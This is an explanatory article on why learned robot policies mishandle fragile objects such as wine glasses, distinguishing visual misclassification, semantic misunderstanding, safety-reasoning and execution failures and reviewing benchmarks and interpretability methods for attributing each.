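# Why robot policies mishandle fragile objects: telling visual, semantic and safety-reasoning failures apart

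## How a robot policy handles an object, and what it means to explain a breakage

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, an instruction and readings of the robot's own joints into movements. Companies and university laboratories now train these policies for household work. Many household objects are fragile, so finishing the task is only part of what an owner wants. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulation benchmark from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of a robot that picks up an egg but cracks it. A safe success is a run in which the robot completes the task without damaging the object.

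Suppose someone asks a robot to put a wine glass in a rack, and the gripper crushes the bowl of the glass. The policy may have classified the glass as clear plastic, which is a visual misclassification. It may have recognised a wine glass but not encoded that wine glasses break, or it may have misidentified which object the person meant. Both are semantic misunderstandings. It may have got all of this right but failed to infer that the glass needed careful handling, which is a safety-reasoning failure. Or it may have selected careful handling, but the movement, grip force or sensing was not good enough to carry it out, which is an execution failure. The broken glass looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs. For example, more training images of glassware won't help a policy that already recognises glassware but grips it too hard.

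*Meet Memo, a home robot that can grab wine glasses* (Min, 2025) reports on a robot from the Californian start-up Sunday Robotics that lifts two wine glasses with one hand in demonstrations. A cofounder claims that it broke none in more than 20 live sessions, but this is the company's own count and doesn't explain why the glasses survived. Sunday trains the robot on recordings from people wearing sensor gloves, including the force they use on different objects. The robot might therefore reproduce a human grip on wine glasses without having learned any general fact about glass.

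### Two ways to build the system

In one common design, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, plans the task, and a separate controller moves the arm. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for example, a VLM breaks the job into steps and calls an action model as a tool, sending it instructions in ordinary language. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes this design with two probability distributions. The planner draws a subgoal l from p(l | o, I), where o is the observations and I is the person's request. The controller then draws a movement a from p(a | o, l), which does not include I. If the person said "careful, it's my grandmother's glass" and the planner's subgoal is "pick up the glass", the controller never receives the warning.

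The controller need not be a learned model. In *Exp-Force* (2026), a VLM uses one image from the robot's wrist camera, along with records of similar earlier grasps, to predict the smallest force that will lift the object without letting it slip. It makes this prediction before the gripper touches anything.

The other design is end-to-end. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained VLM and trained further to turn images and words into robot actions. The two designs overlap, since the controller under a VLM planner is often itself a VLA. How closely the planner and controller communicate matters a good deal. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) paired OpenAI's general-purpose model with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on a simulated benchmark. The VLA alone succeeded in 6.91% of runs. Success was 5.83% when GPT-6-Astra supplied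 only subgoals, and rose to 25.83% when it could also review and revise the proposed movements, four at a time, before the robot made them. Some of that gain comes from GPT-6-Astra's own skill, since it reached 15.56% when it steered the arm by itself, but subgoals in words brought no improvement. A planner that supplies only subgoals would have to convey its knowledge about glass through them too.

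### One grasp, from image to gripper

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a recent VLA in enough detail to trace how it would process the wine glass. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including a few earlier frames from each. A vision encoder converts the pictures into tokens, which are lists of numbers. A backbone of 4 billion parameters, which began as an ordinary VLM, takes in these tokens along with the text of the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It processes all of this into internal activations without having to produce the word "glass".

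A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, generates the movements. It uses the backbone's activations to refine random noise into a chunk of 50 future actions in five steps. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes this technique, flow matching, for the earlier π0.5. In training, the network learns the direction that leads in a straight line from a sample of noise to a chunk of movements that a human demonstrated. At run time, it follows the learned directions. The resulting numbers are on a normalised scale. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which describes a much larger model of the same general kind, explains that the software then undoes the normalisation and sends the numerical commands to the robot one after another.

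Most of the robots that Ai and colleagues use receive 50 commands per second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 actions of a chunk in 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, by which time a new chunk is ready. A simple feedback controller moves each joint towards its commanded position, and the gripper's two parallel jaws close on the glass.

The grip is set by a few of the many numbers in the chunk, and no step in this sequence has to take the form "the object is fragile, so use four newtons". With position commands of this kind, the pressure on the glass depends partly on how far inside its surface the commanded jaw position lies. An error in that position is one of several ways the force can be wrong even when every earlier step was right.

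### What a careful grasp requires

Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, describe the ideal grasp as firm enough to hold the object securely and gentle enough not to damage it. They add that the properties needed to find this balance, such as mass, elasticity and friction, are seldom known precisely beforehand. For the wine glass, the information has to pass through a chain of four links:

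1. what the object is: a wine glass, made of thin glass, perhaps with a visible crack;
2. what the person is asking for, and that an object of this kind breaks under pressure;
3. that the robot must therefore hold this object lightly;
4. the light grip itself.

Such a chain is unusually easy to inspect in an older system, *DeliGrasp* (Xie, Valentini and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 estimates an object's mass m, stiffness, and friction coefficient μ against the gripper from a short description of the object. The minimum holding force is then F = mg/μ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The gripper closes gradually, at a rate that depends on the stiffness, until the measured contact force passes F.

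Take a glass of 150 grams and the friction value of 0.33 that Xie and colleagues assume for their own test objects. The formula gives about 4.5 newtons, summed over both fingers. Now let the description be wrong, so that GPT-4 estimates the mass of a 450-gram steel goblet. The same formula gives 13.4 newtons, which their gripper can deliver. Every step after the identification is correct and the glass receives three times the force it needs. (Whether that cracks it depends on the glass.)

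In ten attempts at each of twelve delicate or deformable objects, this method picked up the object without disqualifying damage in 80% of trials. Closing the gripper until it hit its force limit succeeded in 28.3% of trials. When GPT-4 chose the controller's settings directly, without first estimating the object's physical properties, the success rate was still 70%, so most of the improvement came from having a language model fit the grip to the object, and less came from the explicit physical estimates. The twelve objects did not include a wine glass, and the formula has no term for fragility. The grip is gentle because the designers decided in advance to use close to the minimum force on every object. They therefore supplied the third link themselves, whereas an end-to-end VLA has to learn it in training.

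The last link can fail by itself. DeliGrasp failed in all ten attempts on a 900-gram bag of rice because its formula calls for 26.5 newtons and the gripper can apply only 16, so a better estimate of the mass would not have helped. The command can also be too coarse. In the GPT-6-Astra study, the model could only set each hand of one humanoid robot to open or closed, so it could not command a lighter grip, whatever it knew about glassware.

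### What counts as the cause

A breakage is due to a stage of this chain if correcting that stage alone would have prevented it. Research on language-model agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, makes this idea precise. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step of a failed run as the earliest single step that an oracle could replace with the ideal one to make the run succeed. *CORRECT* (2025) uses the same test. For the wine glass, the test applies to the stages of the chain instead of steps, and correcting a stage means giving the rest of the policy the output that stage should have produced.

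The word "earliest" is needed because correcting a late stage prevents almost every breakage, even when the fault began in an earlier stage. If only one stage is faulty and the stages after it work properly, the outcomes should be as follows.

| Faulty stage | Supply the object's true identity | Supply the request's meaning and the fact that the object breaks | Supply "hold this lightly" | Impose the light grip |
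|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual misclassification | intact | intact | intact | intact |
| Semantic misunderstanding | broken | intact | intact | intact |
| Safety-reasoning failure | broken | broken | intact | intact |
| Execution failure | broken | broken | broken | intact |

Imposing a light grip saves the glass in every row, so its success is very little help in identifying what went wrong. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between repair and cause for software agents. When several repairs would each have rescued the run, it looks for the step that introduced the error, not later steps that only passed it on.

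A breakage is harder to explain when the policy has two faults at once. Suppose it mistakes a glass for plastic, but would have squeezed just as hard had it recognised the glass. The glass still breaks if the policy is told what the object is, but survives if the policy is told to hold it lightly. The earliest successful correction therefore points to safety reasoning, and the explanation leaves out the visual error. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which robots carry out laboratory experiments, instead picks the earlier error that would have been enough by itself to cause the failure, which here is the visual one. The first rule identifies the single repair that would have saved the glass, and the second identifies where the run first went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes these as the decisive step and the origin. With a robot, it seems best to name both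 faults, which means testing what the policy sees separately from testing which correction saves the glass.

Some breakages have no cause in this sense. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sets aside diffuse failures, in which a run fails without any one decisive mistake. A slightly wrong depth estimate, a slightly fast approach and a slightly tight grip might together break a glass that would have survived any two of them. Correcting any one of the three would then have saved the glass, so calling the earliest one the cause is a convention. In other cases, no available action would have prevented the breakage. A glass with a deep crack, for example, may break under any grip strong enough to lift it. *WhatIf* (2026) reconstructs the physical conditions of a failed attempt, including mass and friction, and computes how much better the best available action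 would have done. If it would have done no better, the choice of action was not to blame.

### Asking the question of a policy without modules

The definition still applies to an end-to-end VLA, which has no perception module whose output an engineer could replace. The four links are claims about information, and engineers can change the information that reaches a policy even when they can't separate its parts. π0.7 is convenient for this because its prompt can contain a description of the next subtask, pictures of the desired near future, and labels for the speed and quality of the run. Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt during training, so that the model also works with any subset of them.

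An experimenter can therefore run the task with "put the wine glass in the rack", run it again with the subtask "pick up the thin, breakable glass gently", and compare how many glasses break. This is a simple case of oracle substitution, which means giving one stage the correct information. If the glasses stop breaking, the policy could already grip lightly but lacked something that the subtask supplied. If they keep breaking, the result is less clear, because training may never have paired the word "gently" with a weaker grip.

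A sentence about a wine glass may help a policy even when the camera image already shows the glass. Hu and colleagues gave a VLM planner a text description of the scene that included the true contacts between objects, taken from the simulator. This version performed best of those they compared, although in principle the image already contained the information. They suggest that VLMs tend to neglect images as tasks get harder. Another possible explanation is that contact is often hard to see in an image, in which case the text did add information. Either way, having an object in view does not guarantee that the facts about it inform the decision.

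### Failure labels describe symptoms

Robotics papers commonly sort failures by what an observer can see. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, had eight robotics experts watch 500 recordings of a π0.5-based policy doing simulated household chores. Their findings fell into ten categories: task confusion, abrupt termination, semantic confusion, navigation failure, improper object handling, skill failure, collision, execution order confusion, placement failure and grasp failure. The list helps show where a policy struggles. But a crushed wine glass would presumably count as improper object handling, defined as failing to hold or carry objects properly, and any of the four causes could produce that.

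Other labels have the same problem. "Semantic confusion" means that the robot confuses objects, either because it misidentifies one of them or because it identifies both correctly but misreads the request. "Grasp failure", the most common category across tasks, sounds like a fault of the hand, but Rasouli and colleagues report that perception errors, namely wrong estimates of depth and position, are common among these cases.

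Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, also attach causes to their labels. They ran four policies on a cheap tabletop arm for 320 trials. One label, "state mismatch", covers cases where the policy continues from a false picture of the situation, for example by trying to transport an object after a failed grasp. They count state mismatch as a "semantic" failure, a category that covers both misunderstanding the scene and failing to connect the instruction to it. For the wine glass, these are different links of the chain. The transport example may even begin as an execution failure, when the object slips and the policy does not register the loss.

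The failure figures don't establish the cause either. State mismatch appears in 98% of the failures of ACT, a policy with no vision-language pretraining, and in 46% of those of π0.5. The difference could mean that pretraining supplies knowledge about objects and instructions, or only that π0.5 is better at noticing an empty gripper. Yu and Qiu say that each failed trial received one primary label, but the four percentages for ACT add up to about 300. All 18 of ACT's failures in the packing task are labelled with unstable grasping, repetitive movement and state mismatch, and the counts don't show which came first.

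The order matters because a fault can show up well after it occurs. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), a robot stacks cubes, each a little off-centre, and the tower falls only at the third cube. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) allows for this delay by recording a failure's type and root cause separately. Both come from video, though, and a video of the wine glass shows how the gripper closed but not what the policy took the glass to be. Asking the planner for a diagnosis may not help either, because the GPT-6-Astra study found that the model often struggles to identify why a task failed. In one simulated task, it judged that a mug was hanging on its peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

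## Visual misclassification: the robot does not see what the object is

A policy can misperceive the wine glass in four ways. It can miss the glass altogether, for example when the glass is clear and stands in front of a white wall, and move the arm as though the shelf were empty. It can detect the glass but misidentify it, for example as a candle holder. It can recognize a wine glass but mistake the material for plastic, since some wine glasses are plastic. Or it can identify both the object and its material but miss its state, such as a crack in the bowl, wine up to the brim, or a base that hangs over the edge of the shelf.

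These errors don't matter equally. A policy that misclassifies the wine glass as a glass vase may still grip it gently enough, because vases break too. Misclassifying it as a plastic wine glass is probably worse, because the policy is likely to use the wrong grip even though it has the object type right. State poses a different problem because it changes during the task. A policy that judged the glass correctly at the start may not detect that the robot's own arm has since pushed it towards the edge.

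### When the image does not hold the answer

A camera image sometimes shows a difference between a clear plastic tumbler and a glass one of the same shape, such as a mould seam or a scratched surface. If the policy receives that image and still confuses the two, it has misclassified the tumbler. From further away or at a lower resolution, the two tumblers may look practically the same, and confusing them is then due to missing information rather than misclassification. Raw and boiled eggs present this problem at any resolution because their shells look alike, so more training pictures of eggs won't help.

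One practical test is to show the same frames, at the same resolution, to people or another model. If they can tell the glass tumblers from the plastic ones, the images contain enough information to do so. If they can't, that information is probably absent, although they may also have overlooked a clue.

Touch could supply some of the information the camera lacks. A glass tumbler usually weighs more than a plastic one of the same size, and a boiled egg spins steadily while a raw one wobbles. But the robot gets this information only after contact, so it has to touch the object gently before it has any evidence that the object is fragile. Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *HumanCLAW* about their experiment, in which a VLM steers a simulated human body through furnished houses. The models often fail to register collisions, but they receive only camera images and text. The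 authors write that a contact signal "could be the missing input rather than a missing faculty".

A policy that can't tell the tumblers apart could still treat both as glass. If the policy squeezes hard even though its internal state reflects the uncertainty, the failure is in its safety reasoning.

### Overlooked objects and faulty reasoning

In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to count overlooked objects separately from faulty reasoning. They showed VLMs 438 videos, made with a video generator or a physics simulator, of household robots doing something dangerous. The models watched two seconds of video at a time, without controlling the robots, and had to write a brief analysis followed by either "Safe" or the moment the danger began.

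If a model answers "Safe" and its analysis leaves out a key object, Pu and colleagues call the error a visual entity omission. If the model identifies the objects but does not predict the hazard, they call it a physical reasoning deficit. In one video, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave. The answer from GPT-5.1, now an older model, identified both objects and praised the gentle placement, but did not warn that the container might explode.

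The mix of overlooked objects and reasoning deficits changed with the severity of the hazard. In the mildest scenes, where an injury needs no medical care or the damage costs less than 100 yuan, Qwen3-VL-30B overlooked a key object in 65.5% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 48.0%. In the most severe scenes, which threaten a life or cause damage of more than 10,000 yuan, reasoning deficits rose to 17.2% for Qwen3-VL-30B. Pu and colleagues conclude that the signs of minor hazards are hard to see and that fatal hazards reveal the limits of causal reasoning. Most broken wine glasses would belong to the mildest group, where models most often overlook key objects.

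However, part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Pu and colleagues count omissions only in scenes where the hazard is visually obvious or depends on a physical property such as weight, and reasoning deficits only in scenes where the hazard is hidden or has yet to develop. If severe scenes contain more hidden hazards, reasoning deficits will rise with severity regardless of the models' visual accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B's rate of reasoning deficits was 45.6% across all the hidden-hazard scenes, so the mix of scenes strongly affects how often these deficits are counted at each severity level.

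A wine glass in a tightening gripper is a hazard that depends on a physical property, so the scheme would count an omission if the model didn't mention the glass. But a model that mentions the glass and still answers "Safe" fits neither of the scheme's categories. A model may also detect an object but leave it out of a brief analysis, so an omission doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the object.

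Pu and colleagues also built a monitor that pairs a small, fast model with a larger, slower one. In one video it failed because the important clue appeared only in earlier frames, which the slower model no longer received. This failure also came from missing information, but in this case the camera had recorded the clue and the monitor was designed in a way that discarded it.

### Comparing what is in view with what the model reports

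A stricter test needs an independent record of what the camera showed. HumanCLAW has one because its simulator identifies which pixels belong to which object. In each of 1,218 episodes, the model has to find a piece of furniture or another household object, walk to it and, in about half of the episodes, sit on it. Every half second, the model receives an image, describes the visible objects from left to right, states whether the target is among them, and chooses a movement.

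Siyao and colleagues then compute two rates. The first is the share of episodes in which the target occupied at least 100 pixels of the 512-by-512 image at some point. The second is the share in which the model also acknowledged the target while it was in view. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of visible targets that the model acknowledged.

| Model | Target in view | In view and acknowledged | Share acknowledged |
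|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 69.9% | 64.9% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2% | 55.1% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.7% | 58.1% | 86% |
| Claude-4.8 | 55.7% | 32.6% | 59% |

Siyao and colleagues infer from the strongest models' small gaps that recognition is largely solved. That seems too general, given Claude-4.8's 23-point gap. But they do find that other problems are larger. Of the episodes in which a model failed to find the target, they attribute 38% to incoherent searching and 23% to the model not acknowledging a target that was in view.

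The scoring rules can make these figures too harsh or too lenient. The threshold of a hundred pixels is about 0.04% of the image, so a model can be marked down for missing a sliver of sofa at the edge of the frame. But a model also succeeds if it acknowledges the object only once during the episode. A robot about to close its gripper needs to recognise the glass at that moment, and having recognised it ten seconds earlier may not be enough.

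HumanCLAW's design would carry over to the wine glass fairly directly, although its targets are things like beds and toilets, which are much easier to see than clear glass. The simulator would record when the glass, or the crack in it, was visible. The experimenter would then ask the model separately whether an object is present, what it is, what it is made of and what state it is in, and would count a wrong answer as an error only if the simulator's records show that the image contained the right one. This would work for a VLM planner, but a VLA that outputs only movements can't answer these questions, so the experimenter needs another way to find out what the policy takes from the image.

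### Measuring which parts of the image affect the movement

One way is to alter the image and watch the action. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, do this with a measure that they call the Interventional Significance Score. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy on the original camera images and record the predicted action, a*.
2. Divide the images into small patches and blur a random selection of them. Blurring removes detail without leaving black holes unlike anything in the training images.
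3. Run the policy on the altered images, record the new action aₖ, and compute the squared difference ‖aₖ − a*‖².
4. Repeat this with many random selections (Zhang and colleagues use 100), and credit each patch with the differences from the runs that blurred it.

If p is the probability that a patch stays sharp, N is the number of runs, and mₖᵢ is 1 when patch i stays sharp in run k and 0 when it does not, the score of patch i is

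Sᵢ = [1 / (N(1 − p))] × Σₖ (1 − mₖᵢ) ‖aₖ − a*‖².

The divisor is the expected number of runs that blur the patch. A patch with no influence still scores above zero because each run also blurs other patches. The scores are therefore meaningful as a ranking of the patches.

The squared difference replaces a comparison between two probability distributions over actions. The substitution is exact if those distributions are bell curves of the same fixed width, each centred on one action. It can fail when the policy has two good options. For example, if a robot could lift the wine glass by the stem or the bowl, a slight blur might make it switch grasps and produce a large difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

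The next step is to sort the patches by relevance. Patches showing the robot's arm or gripper, the task's objects, or the surfaces supporting those objects count as relevant, while those showing walls, reflections or unrelated objects count as irrelevant. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the most influential patches that are irrelevant. If 30 of the 100 most influential patches show the wallpaper behind the wine glass and the other 70 are relevant, the ratio is 0.3.

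Zhang and colleagues computed this ratio for π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, 18 of which it had trained on. The policy succeeded in about 59% of trials on the trained tasks and 24% on the others. With the cutoff set at the top 10% of patches, the ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the policy tended to do worse on tasks where its actions depended more on irrelevant parts of the image. They tried five cutoffs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation, which probably overstates the result somewhat. The correlation also doesn't show that the background caused the failures, because a task's unfamiliarity could both lower the success rate and spread the policy's sensitivity across the image.

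The score shows that particular pixels affect the action, which a map of the model's attention weights does not establish, but it cannot show that the policy identified the object correctly. Blurring the wine glass may change the action a great deal because the policy needs those pixels to locate the glass, and it would need them just as much if it had misclassified the glass as plastic.

The actions in this experiment make the problem worse. Each action consists of seven joint angles and one command to open or close the gripper, and the score adds up the changes in all eight numbers. Most of the score could reflect where the arm goes, and almost none of it how hard the fingers press. To study fragility, an experimenter could apply the same method to the gripper command alone, on a robot whose gripper accepts intermediate settings. Replacing the glass with a plastic copy in the same position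 would then be more informative than blurring it, because the material would change but the location would not.

Under these definitions, a second wine glass next to the target is an irrelevant distractor because the task doesn't involve it. A policy that ignored the second glass completely would get a better ratio, but it might knock the glass off the shelf.

The method is also slow, taking 5.18 seconds per analysis compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so it is better suited to analyzing recorded failures than to running during a grasp.

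### When expectations override the image

A model can take in visual information and still answer from what usually occurs together. Zhou (2026) studied this in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, using photographs of construction sites. For each of 355 scenes, Zhou made two versions with the same worker and excavator. The worker stands within the excavator's reach in one and well away from it in the other. Two VLMs had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

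Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly flagged 74% of the scenes with a distant worker, and InternVL3.5-8B flagged all of them. Distance made little difference. Qwen still wrongly flagged 66% of the scenes in the quarter where the worker stood furthest away. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen answered "HAZARD" for 11% of the scenes.

Subtracting scores between these versions separates the effect of the worker's presence from the effect of the worker's position. The score measures how strongly a model favours "HAZARD" over "SAFE". For Qwen, adding a distant worker to an empty scene raised the score by 1.48 on average, and moving that worker into the danger zone raised it by another 0.62. The worker's presence therefore raised the score 2.4 times as much as the move into danger. The ratio for InternVL was 3.2, but this model answered "HAZARD" even with the worker removed, so the excavator and the wording of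 the question were enough to produce that answer.

Zhou argues that most of these errors are not visual. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could tell near scenes from far ones with a score of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhou then used such probes to sort Qwen's 263 false alarms. In only 8.4% did the model fail to detect the worker or the excavator, and in another 17.9% it misread their positions. In 58.6%, the probes identified both the objects and the distance correctly but the model still answered "HAZARD", so better vision would not fix these cases.

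The evidence is weaker outside the edited images. On 140 unedited photographs, Qwen judged only 8 of the 70 safe scenes to be safe, but the probe for near and far scored 0.521, barely above chance. The model may have encoded the distance in a form the probe could not read and then not used it, or it may have failed to encode the distance in these more cluttered scenes, which would be a visual error after all.

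Zhou's models erred towards caution, and they answered questions about photographs without controlling a robot. The same kind of expectation could make a robot less careful with a wine glass. Clear cups at a picnic are usually plastic, so a policy might grip a real wine glass harder on a picnic blanket than on a dining table. An experimenter could check this by keeping the glass and its position fixed and changing only the surroundings. If the grip tightened on the blanket, the experimenter could tell the policy in words that the cup is glass, much as the SafetyALFRED benchmark compares images with text descriptions, or probe the vision part of the policy for signs that it registers the glass as fragile. A looser grip after the statement would suggest that the policy had mistaken the glass for plastic or had not used what the image showed about its material.

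## Semantic misunderstanding: the robot misreads the request or does not know that the object breaks

Telling a policy that a cup is glass helps only if the sentence affects its movements and the policy has learned that glass breaks. Either condition can fail without the other. A robot has misread the request if it is asked to put a wine glass in the rack and puts a tumbler there instead, or if it grips the wine glass equally hard whether or not the person adds "gently". If nothing in its training has linked wine glasses with breaking, the robot doesn't know that they are fragile.

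These two kinds of semantic misunderstanding need different tests and different repairs. An experimenter can find a misread request by changing the instruction and checking whether the movement changes with it. To find missing knowledge, the experimenter keeps the instruction the same and checks whether the model can tell breakable objects from sturdy ones. A robot that reaches for the wrong glass will still do so after training on thousands of labelled pictures of fragile objects, and practice at following instructions won't teach a robot that glass breaks.

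### Changing only the instruction

A high success rate on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence that a policy uses its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained and tested without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the image alone was usually enough to identify the task.

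A fixed-scene test removes this clue by keeping the objects where they were in training and changing the instruction to a different task that is also possible in that scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a test, LIBERO-CF, from the scenes of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Some of LIBERO-CF's 50 tasks name an object that was only part of the background in training, and some include objects that were absent from the final round of training.

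Fang and colleagues record whether the gripper touches the object named in the new instruction, whether the robot completes the new task, and how often it carries out the old training task instead. A robot that carries out the old task has seen and moved well enough to finish a task, so poor vision or motor control is an unlikely explanation. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment on the original LIBERO tasks, with and without the instruction.

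| Policy | Touches the newly named object | Completes the new task | Completes the old task instead | Original tasks, with instruction | Original tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% | 97.1% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% | 94.2% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% | 96.9% | 51.7% |

π0.5 completed the old task more than four times as often as the one in its instruction. It can use language, however. In one group of LIBERO tasks, ten different tasks share a single scene, so the policy had to learn to tell them apart by their instructions. There π0.5 succeeded in 98.0% of trials with the instruction and 10.2% without it, which is about what it would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

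Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, used the same kind of test to find out which parts of an instruction π0.5 follows. They wrote 59 new instructions for LIBERO scenes and ran each one 20 times. Success fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones, but the drop was uneven:

- 31.7% when the instruction asked the robot to open a drawer instead of moving an object
- 29.3% when it named a different object
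- 11.0% when it described a different one of two identical objects, for example by what stood next to it
- 0%, or none of 260 trials, when it named a different destination

A robot that ignores descriptions of the destination would put the wine glass in the rack even if the person had asked for it on the table. Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 ignores these descriptions almost completely. They may be right, but their figures count only completed tasks, so a trial in which the robot carried the bowl towards the correct place and dropped it on the way would also count as a failure. Recording where the robot was heading when it let go would distinguish ignoring the destination from dropping the object, much as Fang and colleagues distinguish touching the right object from finishing the task.

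Neither benchmark tests a word such as "gently". Checking whether the gripper touches the right object would not test this, because it touches the same glass with or without the word. An experimenter would have to keep the glass in place, add or remove "gently", and record the grip, using a neutral word such as "now" as a control. If "now" changes the grip as much as "gently" does, the policy is reacting to the change in wording rather than to its meaning.

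### Why a policy can learn to ignore words

Robot training data usually pair a single instruction with many camera frames. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked how much the instruction adds by training a classifier to guess it from one randomly chosen frame. The remaining uncertainty (entropy) was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, practically zero, for a LIBERO dataset with ten instructions, and 7.2 × 10⁻² for a dataset of their own with 75 instructions.

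Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, a later paper from the same group, work out the consequence. Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction, and let H(x | y) be the uncertainty about x that remains once y is known. The amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action is

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

If the instruction can be predicted from the image, the conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, and a policy that ignores language fits the training data almost as well as one that uses it. Xu and colleagues argue that training tends to produce the policy that ignores language because that policy is simpler.

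The same reasoning applies to "gently". If every demonstrator held wine glasses lightly, whether or not the instruction included the word, then "gently" adds no information about the grip, and the policy can fit the data while ignoring it. For the word to affect the grip, the training data would have to show the same object gripped in two ways, with "gently" marking the lighter grip.

### Misread or outweighed

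Some of the failures in LIBERO-CF may be grounding gaps, in which the policy has the relevant information but doesn't act on it, rather than misreadings. Fang and colleagues took 15 of the tasks, removed the object that the robot had handled in training, and gave the same new instructions. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. In some of the earlier failures, the policy could probably connect the words to the right object, but the familiar object influenced its movement more. Part of the gain could also be luck, since removing an object leaves fewer wrong ones to touch. Running the emptier scene with no instruction would show how much of the gain is luck.

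If the instruction has a weak influence, one remedy is to strengthen it. Fang and colleagues compute the movement twice, once with the instruction and once from the images alone, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_image + ω(a_instruction − a_image).

Suppose the policy would close its jaws to 60 millimetres without an instruction and to 62 millimetres when told to be gentle. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the jaws stop at 63 millimetres. If "gently" has no effect on the predicted grip, the difference is zero and multiplying it won't help. In the best version, a separately trained model without language supplies a_image. This raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% but cut its completion of the old ones from 60.9% to 36.2%.

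Changing the training data can address that problem. In *CAST* (2025), a VLM proposes another plausible instruction for a recorded scene, and a policy that follows simple movement commands generates matching actions. These examples are added to the training set so that the policy being trained can no longer infer the instruction from the image alone.

It is less clear how well this works with larger sets of tasks. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on one new task and raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorization. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, it succeeded in 28% of trials on the new tasks, but in only 4% when they mixed the five with all 40 original tasks. A small number of varied instructions may have little effect if most of the training data still pairs each scene with one task.

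The problem also affects world action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports that one of them, LingBot-VA, completed the new task in 12.3% of LIBERO-CF trials and the old one in 48.1%. After a repair designed to strengthen the instruction's influence, it completed the new task in 29.8% and the old one in 28.9%, so it still did the old task about as often as the one in its instruction.

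### The wrong task, the wrong object, or the wrong purple thing

A policy can also follow two requests given separately but fail when one prompt combines them. In *APT*, Xu and colleagues used a single prompt to tell a real robot to put a tea bag in a storage box and close it, then put a pepper on a blue plate. π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 20 trials of the storage job and 27 of 30 trials of the plate job when it received them separately, but it failed all 20 trials of the combined prompt.

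Xu and colleagues attribute 12 of these failures to task identification, meaning the robot did the wrong job or switched jobs at the wrong time. In one case, it put both the tea bag and the pepper in the box and stopped. They attribute the other 8 to grounding within the task, meaning the robot did the right job with the wrong target, and none to physical execution. Unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely cause, because π0.5 coped with reworded instructions when given the two jobs one at a time.

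Their own method first trains the action expert without language and adds instructions afterwards. It succeeded in 13 of the 20 trials, and 6 of its 7 failures were language errors. This is a small test by the developers of a competing method, but the breakdown is more useful than a success rate because different errors need different repairs. Splitting the request into separate prompts might be enough for a robot that merges two jobs and puts the wine glass in a box with the cutlery, but not for one that picks up the wrong glass.

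Xu and colleagues also scored language-following separately from execution in a simulated pick-and-place test. With familiar objects, π0.5 followed the instruction in 98% of trials and completed the task in 84%, so most of its failures were physical. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it followed the instruction in 62% and completed the task in 50%, so about three quarters of its failures came from not following the instruction.

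However, a failure to follow an instruction may have a visual cause. In their earlier paper, Xu and colleagues asked a robot to pick out a grape from among many other objects. The training for this task included an eggplant but no grape. π0.5 often went for the eggplant, which is also purple but has a very different shape. In the ten trials with an unfamiliar background, they counted two in which it mistook the eggplant for a grape.

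This has at least three possible explanations. The policy may have classified the eggplant as a grape because of its colour, which is a visual misclassification. It may have told the two objects apart but failed to match the word "grape" to the right one, which is a misread request. Or it may have repeated a movement learned in training, where the eggplant was one of its targets.

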